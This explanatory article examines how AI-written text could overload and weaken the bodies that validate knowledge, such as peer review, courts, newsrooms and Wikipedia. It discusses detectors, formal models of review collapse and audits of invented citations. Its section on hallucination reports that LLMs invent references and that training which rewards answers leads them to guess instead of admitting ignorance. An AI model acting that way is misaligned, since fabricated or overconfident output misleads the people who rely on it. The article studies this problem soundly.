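# How AI-generated content could degrade the institutions that validate knowledge

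## What these institutions check and what AI-written text changes

Scientific journals, courts, newsrooms and encyclopedias check claims for people who cannot check them themselves. Each is a validating institution, a body whose accepted procedure for checking claims lets outsiders rely on those claims. A claim that passes earns a public mark, or certificate, such as acceptance by a journal. The certificate is informative to the extent that good work earns it more often than bad work does.

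Large language models (LLMs) are the AI systems that generate text in products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, anyone has been able to use them to produce a fluent paper, legal brief, news story or encyclopedia article in minutes. Someone still has to check that text, and the number of qualified checkers has not grown to match.

### How four institutions check a claim

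A journal editor reads each submission and turns away the plainly unsuitable ones, which is called desk rejection. The editor sends the rest to reviewers, researchers in the same field who usually work unpaid and who report on the methods, the reasoning and the importance of the result. The editor then accepts the paper, rejects it or asks for changes. In computer science, large conferences do the same job on a fixed timetable. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports that NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences, received 9,122 submissions in 2021 and relied on more than 8,000 volunteer reviewers.

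Courts rely on each side to check the other. Lawyers file briefs that cite statutes and earlier decisions, and the other side has a strong incentive to look those authorities up and attack any that do not support the argument. The judge checks the ones that matter to the ruling. The two sides can also contest evidence. A party that offers a recording may have to show that it is genuine, and the other side can question the witness who vouches for it. These checks work less well when one side has no lawyer or neither side has much time.

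In a newsroom, an editor asks the reporter where each important claim comes from and whether another source confirms it. Some magazines employ fact-checkers who call the sources again. Many daily outlets cannot afford fact-checkers, so they rely on the reporter's track record and on corrections after publication.

Anyone can write for Wikipedia, and it has no staff of expert reviewers, but its rules require a reliable published source for any statement that a reader might challenge. Volunteers watch recent changes, remove unsupported statements and debate whether to delete whole articles, often after the text is public. They do not do original research to check claims, so Wikipedia inherits the errors of its sources, which can include bad papers that got past a journal.

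None of these checkers redoes the work. Reviewers rarely rerun an experiment, and judges do not read every case cited in a brief. They check a sample, chosen partly by signs that used to take effort to produce, such as fluent technical prose or a full reference list. Nakajima and Mizuno (2026), in *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, name writing complexity as one signal that LLMs weaken. Checkers also assume that most contributors act in good faith, because they don't have nearly enough time to treat every author as a possible fraud.

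*Rethinking Inline Citation Verification in Scholarly Communication* (2026), which draws on interviews with 12 reviewers and a survey of 203 researchers, found that reviewers verify citations selectively. In the *GhostCite* (2026) survey of 30 reviewers, 76.7% did not check references thoroughly, and 80% had never suspected a fake one. The sample is small, but the habit is understandable. When compiling a list of forty works took days, an author who had such a list had probably at least looked at them.

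### Why LLMs invent references

An LLM begins as a statistical model of text. In pretraining, the first stage of its training, it learns which strings of words are likely, and a false sentence can look just as likely as a true one. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, show that this produces errors even if every training document is accurate. They compare writing text with what should be an easier task, sorting plausible statements into valid ones and errors. A model can learn to sort spellings, because spelling follows patterns. Birthdays follow none, so a model that never saw a person's date of birth cannot tell it from the 364 other dates. Their bound is:

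error rate ≥ 2 × (sorting error rate) − |V|/|E| − δ

The sorting error rate is how often the model's probabilities misclassify statements drawn from an even mix of true statements and random errors. |V|/|E| is the number of valid statements divided by the number of plausible errors, and δ measures how badly calibrated the model is. For facts like birthdays, |V|/|E| and δ are both small, so a model that cannot sort the statements must generate errors at roughly twice its sorting error rate. The rate doubles because each error makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test mix, and the model misclassifies it only by giving it a probability above 1/|E|, twice that share. So if 20% of birthdays appear exactly once in the training data, a newly pretrained model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

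References are much the same, since no rule predicts the authors, title and year of an obscure paper. When Kalai and colleagues asked three popular models for the title of Kalai's dissertation, each gave a different wrong answer.

Kalai and colleagues argue that later training, which could teach a model to admit ignorance, often teaches it to guess instead, because most benchmarks give a point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Guessing can therefore raise a model's score but can't lower it.

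In *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) removed one reference from each of 69 biomedical passages and asked 26 models, without web search, to supply it. Of 24,518 responses, 55.4% were invented references, meaning citations to works that a search of four bibliographic indexes could not find. Among the five models first released in 2026, the figure was 35.3%. Even when a model named a real paper with a working identifier, it got the author list wrong about half the time, usually by giving the correct first author and made-up coauthors. Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest rate of invention, 10.2%, largely because it declined to answer 52.1% of the time. When it did answer, 21.3% of its references were invented.

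Web search helps ground references in real records, but *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) found that hallucinated references persist even with search. *ResearchMath-14K* (2026) conjectures that developers reward newer models for citing what they retrieve, and that the models therefore keep producing citations when search is switched off and they have nothing to retrieve. An unsupported citation is a different fault, in which the source is real but does not support the author's claim. Searching an index can't reveal this, so someone has to read the source.

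### Why checking can take longer than writing

Invented references are hard to spot by eye. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) describes them as correctly formatted and suited to their context, and some have got past several expert reviewers. To confirm that a reference is invented, a checker has to establish that the cited work does not exist. Topaz and colleagues searched four indexes for every title and then inspected the near matches by hand. Judging whether an argument holds, or whether an experiment could have produced the reported data, takes much longer, and polished prose no longer helps a reviewer judge either.

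AI-generated text also shifts the work of checking from authors to reviewers. In *AI-Generated Papers in the NeurIPS 2026 Position Paper Track*, NeurIPS (2026) objected that submitting such text "externalises the cost of verifying that work" onto reviewers. Reviewers used to be able to assume that authors had checked their own text, but an author who has not read the AI output closely has skipped that check.

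Tang, Handfield and Garcia (2026) write in *Can We Volunteer Out of the Peer Review Crisis?* that generative AI is doing more to make papers easier to write than to help anyone assess them. They cite an estimate that LLMs reduce professional writing time by roughly 40%. The estimate doesn't cover assessment, so the claim of a widening gap rests on reasoning about the steps involved, not on a timed comparison of the two tasks. The claim is also stronger for some checks than for others, because software can look up a title in seconds but nobody has an equally quick way to find out whether a result is true.

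### Four meanings of "degrade"

People who warn that AI could degrade these institutions may have any of four things in mind:

- Slower checking. Decisions take longer or use up more expert time, even if their quality holds.
- More errors passed. More false or worthless work gets through, whether because the checks have weakened or because more of it arrives.
- A less informative certificate. Good work no longer earns the mark so much more often than bad work.
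- Lost public trust. Outsiders stop relying on the institution, with or without good reason.

A journal can publish more bad papers even if its reviewers remain just as good at telling good papers from bad. Suppose it receives 30 good papers and 70 bad ones, and accepts 60% of the good and 10% of the bad. It publishes 18 good papers and 7 bad. If bad submissions triple and the acceptance rates stay the same, it publishes 18 good papers and 21 bad. Readers should then have less confidence in any given published paper, even though a good submission is still six times as likely to be accepted as a bad one. Acceptance itself becomes less informative only if the extra load makes reviewers worse at telling the two apart, for example if they accept 45% of the good papers and 15% of the bad.

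Editors can also hold off the errors by working harder. *More Versus Better* (Gartenberg, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) finds that the journal *Organization Science* has received 42% more submissions since ChatGPT's release. Its editors reject nearly all the heavily AI-written ones, so the damage there so far is mostly lost time. Public trust depends on what people hear, so it may fall while the checks still work or persist after they have failed.

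### How reliable peer review was before LLMs

Any decline in peer review has to be measured against how reliable it was before AI-written text. In 2014 the organisers of NeurIPS sent about a tenth of submissions to two independent committees. Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, report that the committees disagreed on 43 of the 166 papers that completed the process, about a quarter. Each committee accepted only about half of the papers the other accepted. After correcting for reviewers who were generally harsh or lenient, they found that half of the remaining variation in scores came from opinions that other reviewers of the same paper did not share.

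The 2021 organisers repeated the experiment on a larger scale and got nearly the same result. The two committees disagreed on 203 of 882 papers, or 23.0%, whereas committees choosing at random at the same acceptance rate would have disagreed on 35.1%. A paper that one committee accepted had about a 49% chance of being accepted by the other, compared with 15% for a paper that the first had rejected. So acceptance carried information, but much less than hiring committees tend to assume. Some of the disagreement was over papers that could reasonably have been accepted or rejected. When Beygelzimer and colleagues discounted cases that a chair had marked as borderline, the disagreement rate dropped to 16.0%.

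Submissions to NeurIPS grew more than fivefold between the two experiments, with no obvious rise in disagreement. That counts against the idea that volume alone ruins review, although the organisers had also recruited thousands more reviewers. Agreement also doesn't show that reviewers chose well. As Cortes and Lawrence point out, two committees that both chose papers by the number of references would agree perfectly but choose badly. Seven years later, the scores of accepted 2014 papers showed no correlation with their citation counts. The scores of rejected papers did correlate with citations, so Cortes and Lawrence concluded that the reviewers had been good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying strong ones.

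### What AI-text detectors measure

Much of the evidence on AI writing comes from detectors, software that estimates how much of a text an LLM wrote. Researchers often use Pangram, which its developers describe as a neural network trained to tell human from LLM text (Emi and Spero, 2024). The version that NeurIPS used in 2026 cuts a document into windows of about 250 to 350 words and flags each window whose estimated probability of containing AI-generated text exceeds 0.75. The document's score is the percentage of windows flagged, so a score of 100% does not mean that an LLM wrote every word.

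The results depend heavily on the settings. When the NeurIPS chairs reran their check with smaller windows of about 100 words, the share of papers scoring 90% or more fell from 42.7% to 12.7%. Smaller windows detect AI use in specific passages more precisely, but they also miss more. Of ten papers written entirely by ChatGPT, only seven still scored 90% or more.

A detector can mistakenly flag human text as AI-written (a false positive) or miss AI text. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) tested the detector Pangram on 1,992 human passages and matching passages from four LLMs. Pangram's false positive rate was between zero and 0.1%, depending on the threshold, and it missed between 0.45% and 3.8% of the AI passages, depending on the threshold and the LLM. The passages were news, blogs, reviews, novels and résumés, and included no scientific papers or legal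 briefs.

Later tests on scientific writing confirm Pangram's low false positive rate but not its low miss rate. Nakajima and Mizuno found that Pangram flagged one of 5,000 human abstracts. When they had 23 LLM versions rewrite abstracts, it missed 6.5% of the rewrites by OpenAI's GPT-5 and 79.8% of those by Meta's Muse-Glimmer. Epoch AI, a research group, found that Pangram caught every passage written from a simple prompt but missed a quarter of the scientific passages in which a model imitated a particular author. Both tests used version 3.3.2, which has since been retired. *Pangram 4 Technical Report* (Glickenhaus, Thai and colleagues, 2026) gives the maker's own figures for the successor, 0.0041% false positives and 0.34% misses.

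Human text that an LLM has lightly edited remains the unsettled case for detectors. The NeurIPS chairs tested Pangram on ten samples with LLM proofreading and light copyediting, and it flagged none. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) reports that Pangram flagged 64% to 80% of lightly edited human abstracts. Ten samples are too few to settle the question, which is difficult partly because people disagree about what should count as AI writing.

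For these reasons, a trend across thousands of texts is more reliable evidence than a judgment about one. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, screening 10,000 human manuscripts would wrongly flag ten authors, which would be serious for each of them but would barely affect an estimate of overall AI use. Gartenberg and colleagues therefore report only aggregates, and include two years of submissions from before ChatGPT to show how much text the detector flags when almost none is AI-generated. This baseline does not correct for AI-generated text that the detector misses. If authors move to a model that the detector handles badly, the measured trend can flatten while actual use keeps rising. A high score also does not mean that a paper is wrong.

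### What each kind of evidence can establish

Audits of published work count the faults that got through, so they can show that checks failed but not how many faults the checkers stopped. *The Case of the Mysterious Citations* (2026) notes that a reference audit establishes whether a cited work exists, not whether the work is any good or bears on the text. Auditing tools also introduce errors. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) warns that software can break an identifier when extracting text from a PDF, and that the broken identifier looks just like an invented one.

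Submission records include rejected work, so they are the best evidence on workload, though a rise after 2022 may have causes besides AI. Court rulings and Wikipedia's edit histories document individual failures in detail, but only those that somebody caught, so the count rises when people look harder. Controlled tests can isolate a cause, for example by planting an error to see whether reviewers miss it, but their conditions are artificial. Experiments on trust measure how people respond to a story or a label over minutes or days, which may be a poor guide to what they will believe after years of exposure.

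Formal models show what follows from an assumption, for example that reviewers become less accurate as their load grows. This identifies which quantities are worth measuring, but the models supply no observations.

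## Theory: models of review when papers become cheap to write

Suppose a journal receives 100 good papers and 100 worthless ones, and its reviewers accept 60% of the good and 10% of the worthless. It publishes 60 good papers and 10 worthless ones, so 86% of what it publishes is good. Now suppose LLMs raise the number of worthless papers to 1,000 while the reviewers stay as accurate. The journal publishes the same 60 good papers and 100 worthless ones, so only 37.5% of what it publishes is good.

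The reviewers probably won't stay as accurate. If the journal has 600 hours of reviewing available, the time per paper falls from three hours with the original 200 papers to about 33 minutes with 1,100. If hurried reviewers accept 45% of the good papers and 15% of the worthless ones, the journal publishes 45 good papers and 150 worthless ones, and the share of good papers among those published drops to 23%.

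How far the share of good papers in the journal falls depends heavily on how often reviewers accept worthless ones. If they accepted only 1% of the worthless papers, 86% of what the journal published would still be good, even if it received all 1,000 of them.

This arithmetic leaves out how people respond. Authors may change how they spend their effort or where they submit, and reviewers may change what they look for. Economists and biologists have modeled these responses.

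### Why polish stops sorting authors

In 1973 the economist Michael Spence published a model of hiring that explains how a signal that takes effort to acquire can carry information. Employers can't observe ability directly, but they can see who has a degree. Suppose a degree raises a worker's lifetime pay by 10 units, and earning one takes effort equivalent to 6 units for an able worker and 14 for a less able one. Only able workers will earn a degree, so it identifies them even if the course taught them nothing. If the effort falls to 1 and 2 units, everyone gets a degree and employers learn nothing from it. A signal can take able workers little effort and still identify them, as long as acquiring it isn't worth the effort for the others.

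Fluent technical prose used to be a rough signal of competence, because someone who understood a field could write about it with less effort than someone who didn't. LLMs make it easy for both. There is some evidence of this from hiring. *The Value of Peer Review and the Reward to Reputation* (Fourie, 2026) cites Galdin and Silbert's 2025 finding that employers on a large freelancing platform stopped paying extra for well-written applications once LLMs arrived. Prose was never a pure signal of competence, because it also took more effort from researchers writing outside their first language, whose output has since grown fastest.

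### When a journal rewards substance

Losing a signal would do limited harm if reviewers simply stopped paying attention to it. Bichler and Gopal (2026), in *Certification under Cheap Generation*, ask what happens if they don't. In their model an author divides effort between substance, *x*, which is the work that determines what a paper establishes, and presentation, *y*. The journal accepts the paper with probability:

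e(π0 + s_x·x + s_y·y)

- e is how intensively experts assess papers. A site that only hosts papers has e = 0 and endorses nothing.
- π0 is the part of the acceptance chance that does not depend on the author's effort.
- s_x is how strongly reviewers respond to an extra unit of substance. It is always positive.
- s_y is how strongly they respond to an extra unit of presentation. It is positive if they reward polish, zero if they ignore it and negative if they distrust it.

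The author's cost of effort is (χx² + 2ρxy + κy²)/2θ, where χ is the cost of substance (x), κ is the cost of presentation (y) and θ is the author's ability. The parameter ρ measures how much the two kinds of work compete for the author's time.

Bichler and Gopal compare the journal with a platform that runs the same automated checks for technical validity but has no experts to judge whether a paper matters. They ask whether adding the experts leads authors to do more substantive work. Let A and B be the career rewards for an extra unit of substance and of presentation. An author who weighs these rewards against the costs will choose:

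x = θ(κA − ρB) / (χκ − ρ²)

A reward for presentation therefore reduces substance whenever the two compete for time. The journal's endorsement raises A in proportion to s_x and B in proportion to s_y, so it increases substance only if κ·s_x is greater than ρ·s_y. In other words, reviewers' relative taste for polish has to stay below a threshold, L:

s_y/s_x < L, where L = κ/ρ

Bichler and Gopal also allow for presentation that wastes effort without helping anyone understand the research. If each unit of such presentation has a social cost λ, the threshold becomes L = (κ + λρ)/(ρ + λχ).

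Making papers easier to polish lowers κ, and so lowers L. When polishing a paper took weeks, a reviewer's weakness for good prose did little harm, because authors had little time to exploit it. The same weakness leads authors to put far more effort into presentation when polishing is quick. A journal can therefore start to reduce substantive work even though its reviewers have not changed.

In one of Bichler and Gopal's numerical examples, κ falls from 0.005 to 0.004 while the cost of substance stays at 1. L drops from 0.5 to 0.4, and the reviewers' relative weight on polish rises from 0.28 to 0.46. Before the change, authors put 0.862 units of substance per unit of ability into papers for the journal and 0.816 into papers for the platform. Afterwards they put in 0.754 for the journal and 0.769 for the platform, so the journal does slightly worse than having no expert review. The example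 requires the cost of presentation to be about 1/200 of the cost of substance, and Bichler and Gopal use it only to prove that the reversal can happen.

In the model, reviewers give polish more weight as it becomes easier to produce. Able authors produce more of both substance and polish, so among genuine papers polish still helps to predict substance. When polish becomes easier to produce, the gap in presentation between able and less able authors widens, which makes polish a better guide. A reviewer trying to pick the best papers should use that guide, but doing so encourages the next round of authors to spend their time on polish. Bichler and Gopal conclude that a commitment to ignore presentation becomes more valuable as polish becomes easier to produce, although this makes selection somewhat less accurate.

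This result fails in two cases. If worthless papers are common and more polished than genuine ones, reviewers do best to count polish against a paper. If every author reaches the same maximum level of polish, it no longer helps predict a paper's quality, and a sensible reviewer ignores it. The second case seems closer to what LLMs do to prose, since they give weak and strong authors much the same fluency. Figures, framing and the choice of results to highlight may still vary with ability.

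### How a journal's credibility can collapse

Bichler and Gopal then let authors decide whether to submit at all. They define a journal's credibility as the share of genuine papers among those it accepts:

credibility = N / (N + ψZ)

N is the number of genuine submissions and Z is the number of junk papers that reach reviewers. ψ is the acceptance rate for junk divided by the acceptance rate for genuine work. In the opening example, ψ is one sixth (10% divided by 60%), which gives the same 37.5%.

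An acceptance from a journal with low credibility does less for an author's career, and junk submissions lengthen the queue for review. Some genuine authors therefore submit elsewhere, which lowers the journal's credibility further and gives the rest more reason to leave. If the amount of junk is below a threshold, authors eventually stop leaving and the journal keeps some genuine submissions. Above that threshold, authors keep leaving until the journal has no genuine submissions left.

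In their numerical example, reviewers can handle 1.5 units of papers per period, and authors submit at most 1 unit of genuine papers. The journal receives 0.97 units of genuine work when there are 0.1 units of junk, and 0.73 units when there are 0.4 units of junk. At about 0.68 units of junk, it still receives 0.29 units of genuine work, but slightly more junk reduces that to zero. Reducing the junk afterwards does not bring authors back, because nobody wants to be the first to return to a journal that no one trusts.

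The journal can also collapse below the tipping point if something else drives genuine authors away. With 0.1 units of junk, it can recover unless genuine submissions fall to about 0.01. With 0.4 units, that threshold rises to 0.065, so the journal is more fragile, but genuine submissions would still have to fall a long way before it collapsed.

The example assumes that reviewers accept junk as often as genuine papers (ψ = 1), which is very pessimistic. With the one-in-six ratio, the same equations put the tipping point at about 1.07 units of junk instead of 0.68. If reviewers never accept junk, the journal has delays but does not collapse. It also survives if the amount of junk stays low enough, as in a case Bichler and Gopal give where junk rises from 0.1 to almost 0.2 units and then levels off.

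### What the proofs cover

Bichler and Gopal checked part of their mathematics in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies each step of a proof. They checked the formula for authors' effort, the threshold L for the acceptance rule above, the result that L falls as good presentation becomes easier to produce, and the main steps of the argument for collapse and sudden tipping. Three other results have only written proofs: the threshold applies to other acceptance rules, such as fixed quotas; reviewers may give polish more weight as it becomes easier to produce; and the collapse still occurs when effort, delay and junk all adjust together.

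Lean confirms that the conclusions follow from the assumptions, so any doubt about the checked results must be about the assumptions. The most doubtful assumption is that polishing a paper still competes for the author's time as it becomes easier. If an author can polish a paper by pressing a button, ρ falls to zero, polishing no longer takes time away from substance, and the only remaining harm is whatever social cost λ represents. If κ and ρ fall together, L = κ/ρ need not fall.

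The collapse depends on different assumptions: reviewing capacity cannot grow during the flood, there is only one journal, so authors who leave it do not strengthen a rival, and junk comes from a separate group of producers. Bichler and Gopal do not analyse genuine authors who submit a quick, marginal paper instead of a serious one, which may be the more common temptation.

Nobody has measured whether real journals are above or below L. Bichler and Gopal examined 150,634 reviews from ICLR, a large machine-learning conference whose reviewers score soundness, presentation and contribution separately. In 2024 and 2025, papers with higher presentation scores tended to get higher overall ratings, and this link was 37% to 41% as strong as the link between contribution scores and overall ratings. But the same reviewer gives all these scores, so a good general impression could raise them together.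 Clear writing can also help a reviewer see real merit. L also depends on authors' costs, which no one has estimated.

### How volume and accuracy affect each other

Bichler and Gopal's tipping result assumes that reviewers stay equally accurate however many papers arrive. Bergstrom and Gross drop that assumption in *Screening, sorting, and the feedback cycles that imperil peer review* (2026). In their model, each author has a finished paper and a rough idea of how good it is. Submitting to an elite journal costs *c* and publication there is worth *v*, so an author submits if the chance of acceptance is above *c/v*. If publication is worth five times the cost of submitting, that threshold is 20%. If LLMs halve the cost, the threshold falls to 10%, and more authors with middling papers will submit.

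Authors' own judgment thus does part of the journal's screening, but only while reviews are accurate enough to make a weak paper a bad bet. The loop runs as follows:

1. More papers arrive, and editors either ask more of their best reviewers or turn to less qualified ones.
2. Reviews become less accurate, so weak papers have a better chance of getting in.
3. More authors decide that a long shot is worth taking, and still more papers arrive.

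Rejected papers add to reviewers' workload when several journals share reviewers. An author learns little about a paper from a rejection based on a noisy review, and so is more likely to send it unchanged to the next journal.

In this model, the loop makes a surge in submissions larger and longer but does not cause a collapse. After a one-time shock, submissions slowly return to their old level. Bergstrom and Gross find that less accurate reviewing always leaves authors and reviewers worse off, but it can raise or lower the quality of published papers, so readers don't necessarily lose. A larger pool of submissions can even help at first, because an editor has more to choose from. *A scoping review of simulation models of peer review* describes a simulation by Tan and colleagues in which a journal's quality rises with submissions up to a saturation level and then falls.

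Most journals pay reviewers nothing, so when demand for reviews rises, there is no rise in wages to attract more reviewers. Farooq and Iqbal (2026), in *Reimagining Peer Review Process Through Multi-Agent Mechanism Design*, describe the result as a tragedy of the commons, in which people use up a shared resource because each bears only a small part of the harm. Researchers earn tenure and promotion by publishing and get almost nothing for reviewing. Journals have the same problem, because a journal that requests a review gets all the benefit, while the reviewer is left with less time for every journal that relies on them. Bergstrom and Gross therefore expect editors to send out too many papers for review when they should desk-reject more.

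The strength of the loop depends on how fast review accuracy falls as reviewers' load rises, which is poorly known. In the model by Tang and colleagues, doubling review noise lowers the average quality of accepted papers by 22%. To relate noise to the number of papers reviewed, they mostly assume that it varies with the eighth power of the share of submissions sent to review. Under that assumption, dropping a tenth of the papers at random would cut noise by 57%, which seems implausibly steep. The two NeurIPS experiments do not establish how fast accuracy falls with load, because the number of reviewers grew along with submissions and the load on each may not have risen much.

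You, Cao and Gurevych (2026), in *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI*, put the comparison between load and capacity at the centre of their model. They define verification pressure as the number of claims arriving, multiplied by the cost of checking one, and divided by the community's capacity to check. While the pressure is 1 or less, reviewers can check everything and scores follow the truth. Above 1, they can check only a fraction q of the claims, equal to 1 divided by the pressure, and have to judge the rest by appearances. The correlation between a paper's score and its true value is then:

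correlation = 1 / √(1 + (1 − q)²r)

Here r is the variation in misleading appearances across papers divided by the variation in true value. If the journal in the opening example had just enough capacity for its first 200 papers, 1,100 papers would raise the pressure to 5.5. The correlation would then fall from 1 to 0.77 if r = 1, and to 0.52 if r = 4. The formula assumes that each paper's score blends checked and unchecked judgments. If reviewers instead checked some papers fully and others not at all, the formula would have no square and the correlations would be a little lower.

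You and colleagues add that authors may give up on substance before the scores look bad. In their model, an author stops investing in truth altogether once the return on appearances exceeds the return on the first bit of real work. The return on appearances grows as checking gets rarer. A venue's good reputation would then reflect how well it checked papers in the past. They call this collapse the default outcome, but that follows only if checking capacity stays flat while claims and easy imitation keep growing exponentially.

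### Fixed acceptance rates and inflated denominators

Bergstrom and Gross assume that a journal publishes a fixed number of papers. Many computer-science conferences instead accept a fairly steady percentage. In *Academic Conferences are Potentially Facing Denominator Gaming*, Shan, Gao and colleagues (2026) found that NeurIPS accepted an average of 25.5% of papers from 2021 to 2025, with a standard deviation of only 0.5 percentage points. Acceptance rates at other conferences varied more. At ICML, another large machine-learning conference, the standard deviation was 2.8 points.

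A steady percentage means that every extra submission creates a fraction of an extra place. If a conference accepts a share α of everything, and reviewers reject all the automated papers, the acceptance rate for human papers becomes:

α × (1 + automated papers / human papers)

If a conference keeps its acceptance rate at 25% and rejects every automated paper, one automated submission for every human one would double the acceptance rate for human papers to 50%. The conference would fill the added places with work it used to reject. Shan and colleagues warn that someone could submit thousands of automated papers, expecting them all to be rejected, to improve the chances of a few papers they care about.

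They present this as a threat that has yet to happen. It looks inefficient as an attack. At a conference with 10,000 human papers, an attacker who wrote five of those papers would need to submit 10,000 automated ones to raise the expected number of the five accepted from 1.25 to 2.5. Every other author would benefit just as much, and the organisers would probably notice that submissions had doubled.

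Ordinary authors who submit more weak papers increase the number of submissions just as an attacker would. The journal in the opening example accepted 35% of its first 200 papers. If it kept that rate with 1,100 submissions, it would have to publish 385 papers. Even if those included all 100 good submissions, only 26% of the published papers would be good.

Shan and colleagues suggest setting a range for the number of accepted papers before submissions arrive, which breaks the link between the number of submissions and the number of acceptances. In a strong year, the limit would force the conference to reject good work. It also wouldn't reduce the reviewers' workload, since they would still have to read every submission.

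### If AI also makes checking cheap

All these models assume that expert checking is scarce. If AI could do this checking well, the 600 hours in the opening example would no longer matter, verification pressure would fall below 1, and the loop between volume and accuracy would become much weaker.

Some checks will probably be automated before others. Software can rerun code or test whether numbers are consistent, but judging whether a valid result is worth knowing is harder to automate. Bichler and Gopal separate flawed papers from papers that are valid but marginal, and a validity check removes only the flawed ones. Suppose 100 flawed papers and 900 marginal ones are submitted. Screening out another 1% of the flawed papers leaves reviewers with one fewer paper to read, while screening out another 1% of the marginal ones leaves them with nine fewer.

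Fourie asks whether a journal that cannot read every submission should reject the unread papers or let a machine screen them. In the main example, experts review one paper in four and make no errors, while the machine passes 75% of good papers and 20% of bad ones. Rejecting the unread papers always means that a higher share of published papers are good, but it does not always make acceptance worth more to an author. Readers compare accepted papers with those that were not accepted, and rejecting good papers unread raises the average quality of the second group. With these numbers, screening makes acceptance more valuable than rejecting unread papers does if more than 41% of submissions are good, and less valuable if fewer are. In the opening example, the share of good submissions falls from 50% to 9%, so a flood of worthless papers would strengthen the case for rejection.

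Fourie then gives authors the same tool, so anyone can run the check before submitting and fix whatever it flags. If fixing is easy enough, every paper checked will pass, and readers will learn nothing from a pass. This is Spence's signalling problem again, except that the signal is passing the machine check instead of writing fluent prose.

Fourie reaches this conclusion by assuming that the fixes change what the machine detects without changing what the paper contributes. That is reasonable if an author swaps an invented reference for a real one without reading it, but wrong if the tool finds a mistake in the code or a gap in a proof, because correcting it makes the paper better. Screening might then stop separating good papers from bad while making many papers more reliable.

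### If AI also makes papers better

The opening example assumes that all 900 extra papers are worthless. If half of them were good and reviewers kept their original accuracy, 86% of published papers would still be good. The journal would have too many papers to handle, but few of those it published would be bad.

Bichler and Gopal allow for part of this. In their model, when coding, calculation and data work become easier, authors put more into substance, which works against the effect of easier polishing. They hold constant the difficulty of thinking up a question and interpreting the answer, which limits the gain. If AI made those tasks easier too, substance would increase further. The net effect could therefore be positive, but the theory does not determine which force is stronger.

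They cite an early sign that AI is improving some parts of research more than others. In a twelve-week experiment, 936 AI agents produced 936 studies with code and data. Blinded assessors rated these above recent human preprints for experimental rigour and for how well the measurements supported the claims, but rated the human work higher for novelty and significance. If that pattern lasts, journals will receive fewer flawed papers and more papers that are sound but minor, which validity checks cannot remove.

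### What would count against each model

Counting submissions cannot test these models. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) notes that conference totals do not show whether automation caused the growth or whether any reviewer's workload increased. A test would need records of who reviewed what, how long it took and what they checked. Rejection rates can mislead too, because editors who reject most AI-written papers may be penalising polish, or the papers may have less substance.

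| Claim | Observation that would count against it |
|---|---|
| Heavier loads make reviewers less accurate | Reviewers with more papers each, and no extra time, catch as many errors and agree as often as before |
| Noisier reviews attract weaker papers (Bergstrom and Gross) | A journal's decisions become less consistent, but authors with poor prospects submit no more often |
| Cheaper polish draws effort away from substance (Bichler and Gopal) | Authors who get writing tools by random assignment polish more and do just as much substantive work |
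| Credibility collapses suddenly and does not recover by itself (Bichler and Gopal) | Good authors leave gradually as junk increases, and return as soon as it declines |
| Scores follow appearances once claims outrun checking (You and colleagues) | Scores predict later replication just as well after the share of claims that reviewers check has fallen |
| A surge of weak papers gets more weak papers accepted (Shan and colleagues) | Conferences let their acceptance rates fall during a surge and keep the number of places the same |
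| A machine check loses its value once authors can run it too (Fourie) | Papers that pass remain more reliable than papers that fail, even after authors get the tool |

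## Audits of published papers: invented references and paper mills

An audit looks for faults in papers that are already public. Invented references are easy to audit because a cited work either exists or doesn't, and software can search for it. Paper mills are businesses that sell fabricated or mass-produced papers, or places on their author lists. They are harder to audit because their papers can look like any other weak paper.

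### How Zhao and colleagues counted invented references

The broadest audit so far covers 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, took papers dating from 2020 onwards from four collections. Three of them, arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN, host preprints, which are papers that authors post publicly before peer review. The fourth, PubMed Central, holds published biomedical articles, and the team used a random 10% of its recent papers. They then tried to find every cited work:

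1. They extracted the title from each reference and looked for a similar title in an index built from two large catalogues, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex. This matched 95.1% of the references.
2. An LLM read the rest and removed those that probably cited something other than academic work, such as a news story. That left 2.33% unmatched.
3. They extracted the remaining titles again, more carefully, and repeated the search, which left 1.54%.
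4. They looked up what was left in Google Scholar. They accepted a reference if they found a clear match, or if several papers cited a work with the same title.

Some of the references that fail all four steps are real. The author may have mistyped the title, or the work may have appeared in a journal that the catalogues don't cover. Such failures happened before ChatGPT, and their share stayed fairly stable until late 2022. Zhao and colleagues treat that level as a baseline and count only the rise above it as invented references. If 1% of references had no match in 2021 and 1.4% had none in 2025, they would estimate that 0.4% were invented. The method estimates how many references are invented but doesn't identify which ones.

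The method assumes that ordinary errors would have stayed constant without LLMs. If authors began citing more work too new to be in the catalogues, the excess would include some real papers. But the method also misses some invented references. It checks only titles, so a real title with made-up authors passes, and step 4 can accept an invented work once several papers cite it.

| Collection | References estimated to be invented, August 2025 | Estimated number that month |
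|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central | 0.27% | 8,140 |

If the trend continued to the end of the year, these collections gained 146,932 invented references in 2025. Nearly two thirds of the August total comes from PubMed Central, where Zhao and colleagues appear to have scaled up from their 10% sample.

Topaz, who led the test of 26 models, also led an audit of about 2.5 million biomedical papers in PubMed Central. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) reports that in 2023, one paper in 2,828 cited a work that didn't exist. By 2025 the rate was one in 458, and in the first seven weeks of 2026 it was one in 277.

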